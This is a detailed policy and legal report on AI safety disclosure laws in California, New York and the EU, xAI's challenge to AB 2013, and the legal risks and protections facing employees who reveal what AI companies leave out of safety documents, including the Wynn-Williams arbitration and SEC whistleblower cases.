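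The version Hochul first signed was stricter. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that a developer would have had to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could also have asked to see the protocol with only the redactions federal law required. The final act gives them no such right. Companies can reasonably worry that a state office holding every developer's security plans would attract spies, but officials could have inspected the plans without keeping copies.

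New York could perhaps still get unredacted copies through regulation. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which has the same text as the bill Hochul signed, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, including having companies send it their frameworks. It must also agree to any change from quarterly reporting on internal use, whereas in California the developer sets the schedule.

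In New York, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a large developer that breaks the law repeatedly can face penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Incident reports there are also exempt from public records requests. The exemption for summaries on internal use appears to cite the wrong section of the act, which might give a requester an argument for seeing the summaries. The state could still rely on the general trade secrets exception in its records law to withhold them.

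### What European regulators see

The EU AI Act requires companies to disclose much more to regulators than to the public. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began.

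Every provider must, on request, give technical documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess dangers and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

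Article 78 then requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article refers to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include some disclosures of wrongdoing.

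The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, details what a company hands over. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

A company that signs the safety chapter must give the AI Office its full safety framework. It must also provide a report on each model with systemic risk, usually by the time it releases the model, and may redact only what national security law requires. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so European officials would see some of Ruth's hacking prompts and could judge whether the test was too easy.

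The code requires less public disclosure than California does. Companies have to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards, along with "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. Unlike in California, they do not have to list or justify each removal.

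| Law | In force | What the public gets | Who sees the unredacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Since 1 January 2026 | Framework and summaries of risk assessments, with reasons for redactions | Nobody routinely |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Nobody routinely, unless the regulator adds a duty |
| EU AI Act and code | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026; code voluntary | Summaries where necessary to address systemic risk | The AI Office, from companies that signed the safety chapter |

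The European approach is better for checking trade secret claims because an official can compare the public summary with the full report, but the public has to trust that somebody does so. California's approach gives readers more clues about what is missing, but no official has already read the redacted material.

### What companies have left out so far

There is little evidence on how companies have used their right to redact. As of early December 2026, no regulator or researcher appears to have published a count or audit of redactions under SB 53. The state's first annual report will cover incidents and need not mention redactions. A count of redactions would also miss whatever companies had left out of their summaries.

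The training data summaries that California requires under a different law, AB 2013, show how a company can comply without revealing much, even when it blacks out nothing. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, according to Popular AI. It gives the start of collection as around 2018. xAI's summary is similarly broad. Readers cannot tell from such lists what went into a particular model.

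In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to provide for regular risk reports, and promised that in some circumstances outside experts would review versions with few or no redactions. A reviewer with the full text can tell readers whether the passages missing from the public version change the conclusion. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and no law requires other companies to arrange such reviews.

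Even incomplete documents can help outsiders check whether a company keeps its commitments. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its assessment of the model's hacking abilities.

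### xAI's case against forced disclosure

AB 2013 took effect on the same day as SB 53, but it covers developers of almost any size and has no redaction clause. A developer of a generative AI system available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of its datasets covering 12 topics, including their sources or owners, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The act sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

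xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as such property. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that developers gain an advantage by finding good data their rivals do not use, and that publishing the details would give those rivals "a roadmap".

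xAI argues on two theories that the publication AB 2013 requires is a taking. The first is that forced publication destroys the owner's right to exclude others, so the state must pay however good its reasons are. The second applies if a court treats AB 2013 as ordinary regulation, in which case the court would weigh the cost to xAI, what the company could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the nature of the government's action.

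*Monsanto* also supports California's position. The court found that the company had no claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure, because it knew the terms when it applied for a licence. California could argue that a developer releasing a model today knows about AB 2013 and can choose not to offer the model there. xAI's best answer is that it gathered some of its data while California still protected that data, and that the law covers systems released as far back as January 2022.

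Courts have since ruled both for and against companies challenging disclosure laws. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose the ingredients of each brand. But in 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which is now hearing xAI's appeal, rejected a drug industry challenge to an Oregon law on reporting drug prices, even though the reports could contain trade secrets.

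California replies that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish, according to Popular AI. The state also says the law requires only general descriptions, which help people compare products and judge where a model's biases might come from. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, and that consumers care how a model performs, not what went into it. The state's first point is strong, because other companies have complied. LawAI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published summaries. But xAI can fairly object that the act does not specify how much detail is enough, so a cautious company might reveal more than it had to.

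xAI also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague and forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It wants the courts to apply "strict scrutiny", under which a law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly designed to do so. California wants the more lenient test for factual statements about products. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, supports the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that accurate information about products helps people make informed decisions, and that the law does not appear to burden xAI unduly.

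When Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law in March, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test. The law firm Jones Walker, in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, stresses that he held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional. He later paused the case during the appeal, but companies must still comply with the law. At the Ninth Circuit's hearing in November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

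A victory for xAI on free-speech grounds might threaten SB 53, but a victory on property grounds would not necessarily do so, because SB 53 lets companies redact their trade secrets. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech and disinformation, because the law compelled them to give opinions on contested subjects. A model's score on a hacking test is a fact about a product, so a developer would find it hard to use that ruling to avoid publishing one. It would have a better argument against having to explain which risks it considers acceptable.

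## What does breaking a confidentiality clause cost, and do the threats work?

An employee who reveals what her company left out of its published safety documents can lose her job and her shares, and spend years in a legal dispute. Breaking a contract is not a crime, so she cannot go to prison just for breaching a confidentiality clause. But the same disclosure may also break trade secret law, which allows higher damages and, in some cases, criminal penalties.

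### Penalties that need no judge

A company can dismiss an employee on the day it discovers a leak, and in most of the United States it does not have to prove misconduct first. The employee may lose more in shares than in salary, because technology companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest over several years, and people who leave normally forfeit whatever has not vested. When Facebook, now called Meta, dismissed its policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams in 2017, she lost 13,167 share units. They would now be worth about $8 million, according to the complaint she filed against Meta in June 2026.

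OpenAI went further in its old exit papers, threatening equity that staff had already earned. With either kind of loss, the company can act at once, and an employee who thinks it acted unlawfully has to find the money to sue.

### What a contract threatens and what a court would award

The company needs a court or an arbitrator (a private decision-maker both sides agree to use instead of a court) to impose other penalties. Companies often threaten more in their contracts than a court would award. The table shows how the law usually applies in California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters.

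| Threat | What a California court would normally do |
|---|---|
| Loss of vested equity | Read the term narrowly, against the company that benefits from it |
| A fixed sum for each breach | Enforce it unless the employee shows that the sum was unreasonable when the parties signed |
| Damages | Award only losses that the company proves the breach caused |
| Punitive damages | Refuse them for a breach of contract alone |
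| An injunction (an order to stay silent) | Hesitate to grant one before deciding whether the speech breaks the contract |
| The company's legal fees | Make each side pay its own, unless a contract or statute provides otherwise |

A fixed sum spares the company from proving its losses, which is useful because the harm from a leak is hard to measure. But the sum has to be a sensible estimate of that harm. If a contract charges the same $50,000 for a leak in a bestselling book as for a remark to a neighbour, the sum looks more like a punishment.

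Ordinary damages would be hard to prove in Ruth's case. If she revealed that the published hacking score was false, the company might lose customers, but a judge could be reluctant to compensate it for losing business it had won with a false score. Damages would be easier to prove if she revealed the company's training method and a rival copied it.

An injunction is most useful to a company before publication. Someone who defies a court's injunction can be fined or jailed for contempt. An arbitrator cannot jail anyone, but the company can ask a court to confirm the arbitrator's order, and the court can then enforce it like one of its own. Courts overturn arbitrators' decisions only on narrow grounds, which usually don't include a mistake about the law. An employee whose contract requires arbitration therefore cannot count on getting the results in the table.

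### Trade secret penalties

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the federal law under which companies sue over trade secrets, lets a court award the owner's losses plus any profit the defendant made that is not already counted in those losses. If the defendant acted "willfully and maliciously", the court can add as much as twice that amount. A $1 million loss could therefore become a $3 million judgment, and the court could also order the defendant to pay the company's legal fees.

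The act gives employees some protection. A company that brings a claim in bad faith may have to pay the defendant's legal fees. A company also cannot recover the extra damages or its own fees from an employee it did not notify of her legal immunity for certain confidential reports. A judge can restrict what a former employee does in her next job, but only on evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, not just because she knows one.

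Another federal provision, 18 U.S.C. § 1832, makes it a crime to steal or disclose a trade secret. An individual can go to prison for up to ten years, and an organisation can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically from the secret, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An engineer who takes source code to a rival fits that description. Ruth would not obviously fit it if she gave a journalist the score to warn the public, although a prosecutor might argue that she knew competitors would profit. By contrast, the offence for government officials who leak business information does not require an intention to benefit a competitor.

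### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement two weeks after her dismissal. It forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about Facebook's staff, products, management or finances, or about her own departure. An exception covered good-faith opinions she gave in later jobs, but only if they were not disparaging. Facebook promised not to disparage her, and both sides agreed to arbitrate disputes.

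Her memoir, *Careless People*, was due out in the United States on 11 March 2025. Meta began arbitration four days earlier and asked for an emergency order. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the publisher, Macmillan, attended the hearing but Wynn-Williams did not. She alleges that Meta sent notice to an email address that no longer worked, although it had her current one.

On 12 March the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled for Meta. KQED quotes his finding that the company had "established a likelihood of success on the merits" and would suffer irreparable loss without an order. He told Wynn-Williams to stop criticising Meta, stop promoting the book and retract her earlier critical comments where she could. The order applied whether or not she believed her statements were true. It did not bind Macmillan, which had not signed the severance agreement, so the book stayed on sale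 and became a number one *New York Times* bestseller.

The order therefore did little to keep her allegations from the public, but it has been costly for her. Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, along with compensatory and punitive damages and some of her income from the book. At that rate, 20 critical interviews would cost her $1 million. In March 2026 Meta also asked for $1,500 for each alleged violation of the emergency order, plus its legal fees. No arbitrator is known to have awarded the money.

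Much of the later dispute has been about what counts as "promoting" the book. Wynn-Williams alleges that a Meta lawyer photographed her at a public event and that the company sought penalties for appearances where she mentioned neither Meta nor the memoir. In April 2026 a new arbitrator told her that she would probably violate the order by appearing somewhere she knew the book would be on sale. The following month she sat on a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales without speaking. By her account, Meta then asked for further sanctions, partly because the other panellists had criticised the company.

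Meta says it dismissed her for poor performance and "toxic behavior", and that an investigation found her harassment allegations misleading and unfounded. A spokesman said urgent action was necessary because she had hidden the book project and avoided the usual fact-checking. In a statement reported by Fortune (2026), Meta called the book "divorced from reality" and accused her of using the legal process to sell copies. Meta also points out that she accepted payment in return for her promises. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that the payment was $780,000.

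Wynn-Williams replies that she had no real choice. She was recovering from serious complications of childbirth and needed health insurance for herself and two small children, and Facebook owed her more than $300,000 for business expenses. She alleges that the company would provide the insurance and let her claim the expenses only if she signed, and that it then never repaid most of the money. She also says she relied on Meta's public promise to stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration and its public statement that it did not require staff to stay silent about harassment.

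In June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to cancel the order and stop the arbitration. Wynn-Williams (2026) argues in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that an arbitrator cannot grant an order that the First Amendment would prevent a court from granting. She also relies on a federal law that lets people keep sexual harassment disputes out of arbitration. Meta can answer that she gave up some of her freedom to criticise it when she took the payment, and American courts enforce voluntary promises of silence. That answer is more persuasive for the comments the contract forbids than for an appearance at which she said nothing.

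Labour law might also help Wynn-Williams. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to act together, ruled against some broad severance terms, and NZ Herald cited the ruling as a reason to doubt that Meta would succeed. But federal labour law does not protect supervisors. She led policy teams, so she has to argue that she lacked real power over hiring and discipline.

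The court heard both sides in August, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. In December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described the order as still in force. It quotes an essay in which Wynn-Williams wrote that she had begun to censor herself "without ever meaning to".

Senator Josh Hawley's office (2026) published his letter to Meta in *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*. Hawley, a Republican whose subcommittee had heard the whistleblower's testimony, wrote that Meta does not need to win because "the process is the punishment". He asked the company to name everyone it had pursued over a confidentiality or non-disparagement clause since 2016. An answer would help show how often companies carry out their threats, which outsiders cannot tell because arbitration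 is private.

### AI companies' suits against former staff

AI companies have sued former staff over trade secrets, but the best-known cases concern competition. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about xAI's Grok model. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The following month Scale AI, which prepares training data, sued a former employee and Mercor, the rival he had joined, over documents about Scale's customers.

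The leading criminal case also involved commercial secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while building ties with Chinese technology companies.

None of these cases involved a warning about safety, and no frontier developer appears to have brought a trade secret suit over one. A company would have good reasons not to, since it would have to show that the information was a trade secret and give the defendant's lawyers access to relevant internal documents, and the suit would draw attention to the warning.

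Dismissal avoids most of those problems. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety staff, over an alleged leak. He says he had removed anything sensitive from a document about preparing for advanced AI, then shared it with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denies that his safety concerns led to the dismissal. In either case, the company could dismiss him without having to prove in court that the document contained a secret.

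### Why a weak clause can still keep someone quiet

Suppose Ruth is thinking of giving the true hacking score to a journalist. Her lawyer says a court would probably not enforce the confidentiality clause, because the published score is false. The numbers below are invented.

Ruth thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company will identify and dismiss her, which would cost her $400,000 in unvested shares. She puts the chance of a lawsuit at 30 per cent, and defending it would cost $300,000 even if she won. If the company won, she would owe $500,000, but her lawyer puts the chance of that at only 10 per cent if it sues.

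| Loss | Chance | Amount | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | 50% | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Legal defence | 30% | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| Damages | 3% (10% of 30%) | $500,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | | | $305,000 |

Only $15,000 of the total depends on whether the clause is enforceable. If a new law made it void but the company remained just as likely to sue, Ruth's expected cost would still be $290,000. A rule that made the company pay her legal fees whenever it lost would help her more, cutting her expected legal costs from $90,000 to $9,000 and the total to $224,000. The largest item, the loss of her job and shares, would remain unless the law protected those too.

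The average also understates the pressure on her, because she has a small chance of losing all $1.2 million, which would bankrupt a person with $500,000 in savings. Most of the benefit of a disclosure goes to other people, and she may doubt that anyone will act on what she discloses.

Ruth is also fortunate to have a lawyer. If she had read the contract without one and thought the company had an 80 per cent chance of winning, she would have estimated her expected damages at $120,000 instead of $15,000.

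### Evidence on whether people stay silent

Researchers have little direct evidence about AI companies, so they rely on studies of other workers. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. It compared how reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously, changed in those states after the laws with how they changed elsewhere. Workers there disclosed more negative information, and average ratings fell by a few per cent.

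That is good evidence that NDAs had been suppressing criticism, because the laws changed what workers could safely say but didn't make their employers any worse. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI safety, though. An anonymous review of a bad manager could come from any of thousands of people, but perhaps only ten know the result of a particular safety test, so the company could soon work out who had talked. The laws also covered only unlawful conduct, which a dangerous test result may not reveal.

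Research on non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival, deals more directly with terms that courts will not enforce. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, 2020) uses a survey of about 11,500 American workers. People with non-competes were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states such as California that do not enforce the clauses. They received job offers about as often as other workers, but often gave the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor. Those who expected a lawsuit were more likely to have turned down such an offer.

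The survey cannot fully separate the clause's effect from other differences between people who sign one and people who don't. Prescott and Starr added an experiment in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), telling workers whether their non-competes were enforceable. Workers tended to assume that unenforceable clauses were valid. Correct information changed their beliefs and plans, but some still said the clause would influence whether they took a new job.

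Fear of a lawsuit, which explains these findings, probably affects AI staff too. Many of them can afford legal advice and could find another job quickly, which should make them harder to frighten than the average worker. But they often have far more equity to lose. Someone who ignores a non-compete also gets a better job, while someone who reveals a safety problem may gain nothing and become unwelcome at other AI companies.

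In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 cases of people who spoke out. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker used news reports, interviews and other sources to record what encouraged or discouraged each person and what happened afterwards. They give many results as ranges, in which the lower figure counts only confirmed cases and the upper figure also includes unclear ones.

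Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 43 to 57 per cent suffered damage to their careers. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43 per cent, and social pressure at least 47 per cent. At least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on their report. Fear of legal consequences was confirmed in only 17 per cent of cases, though the evidence was unclear in another 43 per cent.

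The low confirmed figure for legal fears does not show that legal threats are weak, because the sample is a list of famous whistleblowers and leaves out employees who read their contracts and decided to say nothing. Beri and Baker tried to collect information on colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish. The study also does not separate contractual threats from the risk of prosecution. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence agencies, whose staff are also subject to official secrecy laws.

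The findings on retaliation and social pressure are more useful for AI companies. Beri and Baker point out that AI researchers work in a close-knit field and may be giving up very well-paid careers, so they could lose more by speaking out than many people in the sample did. Anonymity would reduce those losses, but it is hard to keep. Only four of the 30 people in the sample sought it, and two of them were later identified.

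## Can a confidentiality clause stop a report to a US government agency?

A confidentiality clause usually can't stop someone from reporting suspected lawbreaking to an official with the power to investigate it. American law limited the use of contracts to hide misconduct from the government long before there were laws about AI. Four general rules matter most to an AI company's employee who has signed a confidentiality clause.

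| Rule | What she may report | To whom | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17(a) | A possible violation of securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC can fine it for obstructing the report |
| Trade secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) | A suspected violation of any law | A federal, state or local official, or a lawyer, in confidence | It has no trade secret claim over the disclosure |
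| Public policy rule | Usually crime, fraud or another serious wrong | Officials most safely; others in rare cases | A court can refuse to enforce the clause |
| Contractor protections, 41 U.S.C. § 4712 | Lawbreaking, waste or abuse connected with a federal contract, or a serious public danger | Congress, inspectors general, certain other officials and the company's own investigators | It may not retaliate |

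### The SEC's rule against obstructing reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created rewards for people who report violations of securities law to the SEC. To support that programme, the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which took effect in August 2011. Under the rule, "no person may take any action to impede" someone from contacting the SEC's staff directly about a possible violation, including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule exempts certain agreements that protect a lawyer's work for a client.

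Securities law is mainly about honesty towards investors, but that can include honesty about AI safety. A developer may be committing fraud if it tells investors that a model passed a safety test which its staff know it failed, and the result would matter to a reasonable investor. An employee does not have to be certain that the law was broken before reporting it, because the rule covers "possible" violations.

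The rule binds any "person", so it applies to privately held companies, which also sell shares to investors and can mislead them. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards. The SEC has also investigated whether OpenAI misled its investors before the board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*.

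### What the SEC has punished

The first case, in April 2015, concerned the engineering company KBR. KBR made employees interviewed in internal investigations sign a statement barring them from discussing the interview "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" and warning that they could lose their jobs if they did. The SEC acknowledged in *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) that KBR apparently had not blocked any reports, but the company still paid $130,000 because the wording could have discouraged employees from reporting.

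KBR said it had never intended the statement to deter anyone from going to the government. Tompkins, a lawyer who writes for government contractors, objected in *SEC Enforcement Action Puts Publicly-Traded Contractors' Internal Investigation Policies in the Crosshairs* (2015) that KBR had paid a substantial penalty although nobody could show that it had impeded a whistleblower. That is a fair complaint about how much harm was proven, but a clause that works leaves little evidence because employees who obey it never contact the SEC.

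KBR's new wording is a useful model for other companies. It says staff may report possible violations of federal law to any agency, inspector general or member of Congress without permission and without informing the company.

The hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in September 2023 over much broader terms. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), its employment contracts forbade staff to disclose confidential information unless the company agreed or a law or official order required it. Confidential information included anything an employee learned at work that could be "deleterious" to the company if disclosed, which would cover most evidence of misconduct. To collect deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees also had to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency.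 The SEC knew of one former employee whom these terms initially discouraged from contacting it.

In 2017, D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff to explain that nothing in their contracts stopped them from going to regulators. It put similar language in its policies, but left the old confidentiality terms in its employment contracts until 2019 and in its exit papers until 2023. The SEC still found a violation, so a company cannot safely rely on a policy that allows reports to regulators while it keeps asking people to sign a clause that prohibits them.

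In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over confidential releases that, the SEC (2024) found, at least 362 customers had signed in connection with credits or settlements. The releases let customers answer the SEC's questions but not contact it first. Permission to answer is of little use if the SEC doesn't know there is a problem to ask about. In *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (SEC, 2024), the SEC's enforcement director said that employment contracts may not bar people from contacting the agency either.

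A contract can also break the rule while expressly allowing reports. Foot Locker let departing staff talk to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. In a large case, the reward can be 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects, enough to make up for a lost career. The SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) found that about 148 people had signed, including senior executives and finance and legal staff. The company paid $148,000, about $1,000 for each person who signed.

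### How secure is the rule?

Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) describes Foot Locker's as the first such case under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, and as a sign that the agency still cares about the issue. But the SEC brought 67 enforcement actions of all kinds between October 2025 and March 2026, compared with 201 in the same months a year earlier, according to Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller's *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (2026).

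The companies in these cases all settled, so no court has decided whether the wording they used impeded anyone. In 2021 a federal judge in New York rejected one challenge to the rule's reach, holding that it can protect people who are not employees. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) argues that the judge was wrong, because Congress forbade employers to retaliate against whistleblowers but never mentioned "impeding" them. That argument has had a better chance of succeeding since June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. One argument for the rule is that a reward programme would achieve little if companies could forbid their staff to use it.

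The rule lets the SEC, but not the employee, bring a case against the company. If the company sues her, she has to raise the rule as a defence. She could point to a section of the Securities Exchange Act that bars a party from enforcing its rights under a contract it made in violation of the act's rules.

Other laws prohibit retaliation. Under Dodd-Frank, an employee fired for reporting to the SEC can sue for reinstatement and twice her lost pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee fired after telling only her manager cannot use it. Knowingly retaliating against someone for giving law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offence is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

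### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024 lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's contracts, including the exit terms that had become public that May. Their law firm's statement, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2024), lists four alleged violations. The SEC's earlier cases give a good idea of how strong each allegation was.

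The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations. Read literally, a promise never to criticise the company covers complaints to regulators as well as newspaper interviews. OpenAI would have had a defence if another term in the same contract clearly allowed such reports. After the D. E. Shaw case, a sentence in a separate policy would probably not have been enough.

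They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. This requirement is very similar to KBR's, and it may be the most harmful of the four terms in practice because an employee who asks for consent identifies herself to the company before any agency knows about her.

A further complaint was that OpenAI made the agreements themselves confidential. An employee who complied with that term could not show the SEC the agreement that broke the SEC's rule. J.P. Morgan's customers had also promised not to reveal the "existence or terms" of their releases.

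The last allegation, that OpenAI made employees give up whistleblower rewards, would be the easiest to prove. The SEC would only have to read the contract, and it had fined Monolith over such a waiver ten months earlier.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with an NDA, including those with investors, make the company tell past and present staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reports that their lawyers favoured significant penalties even for companies that had already corrected their contracts. That matched the SEC's practice, since KBR, D. E. Shaw and Foot Locker all paid penalties after changing their wording.

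OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected "employees' rights to make protected disclosures", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, later added that the company had cancelled its non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents, according to Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Her statement addresses the complaint about criticism, but it does not establish whether the older contracts had required employees to get consent for reports or to waive rewards.

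Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and to request copies of the new agreements (Grassley, 2024). He asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and why. He also wanted to know how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. Any such request would suggest that staff believed they needed permission.

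Grassley set a deadline of 15 August. His staff had already asked OpenAI for documents in July, and when the letter came out, a spokesperson said the company had not yet provided them.

The SEC has never said what it did with the complaint. Shah's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* reports that the agency told Reuters it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says nobody has publicly disclosed whether any action followed. The SEC may have declined to investigate, may have closed an investigation without a penalty, or may still have one open. The allegations fit its past cases well, but outsiders cannot tell without the full contracts whether other terms would have made them lawful.

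OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is much clearer. It says staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without notifying the company. It names the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general, among others, and promises no retaliation for reports made in good faith. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that revealing trade secrets is still forbidden except in protected disclosures, and cited national security as a reason. AIWI warns that internal policies generally do not give employees rights they can enforce in court unless the policies say so, so an employee may also need to check her contract.

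### Immunity for revealing trade secrets

The SEC's rule is no help to someone who wants to tell the Justice Department that her company lied to a federal agency about a model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers a wider range of reports. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), a person is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

- She makes it in confidence.
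- She makes it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
- She makes it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

The first condition excludes an open letter to the attorney general, even though he is an official. The second excludes journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. The word "solely" could cause trouble for an employee who gives her lawyer a file partly to report fraud and partly to negotiate a better exit payment.

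The right to consult a lawyer may be the most valuable protection for AI staff, because a lawyer can work out whether an alarming test result is evidence of a violation before they report it to an agency. An employee can also use a trade secret in a court document, including in a lawsuit over retaliation, if she files it under seal so that the public cannot read it.

Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer there to a policy that explains it. The duty applies to contracts made or updated since the act took effect in May 2016, and it covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. A company that leaves the notice out commits no offence, but it loses the right to extra damages and legal fees if it sues that person under federal trade secret law. That penalty might matter little to a large developer, even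 though an employee who never learned of the immunity might say nothing as a result.

Judges have disagreed about how early in a case an employee can rely on the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a disability insurer sued Timothy Loftus, a manager who had carried boxes of documents out of its office. He said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing, and asked the court to dismiss the case. The federal judge in Massachusetts refused, treating the immunity as a defence that Loftus had to support with evidence. The court did not yet know what was in the documents, whether the lawyer had received all of them or whether Loftus had used them for anything else. The judge also ordered Loftus to hand over the documents while the case continued.

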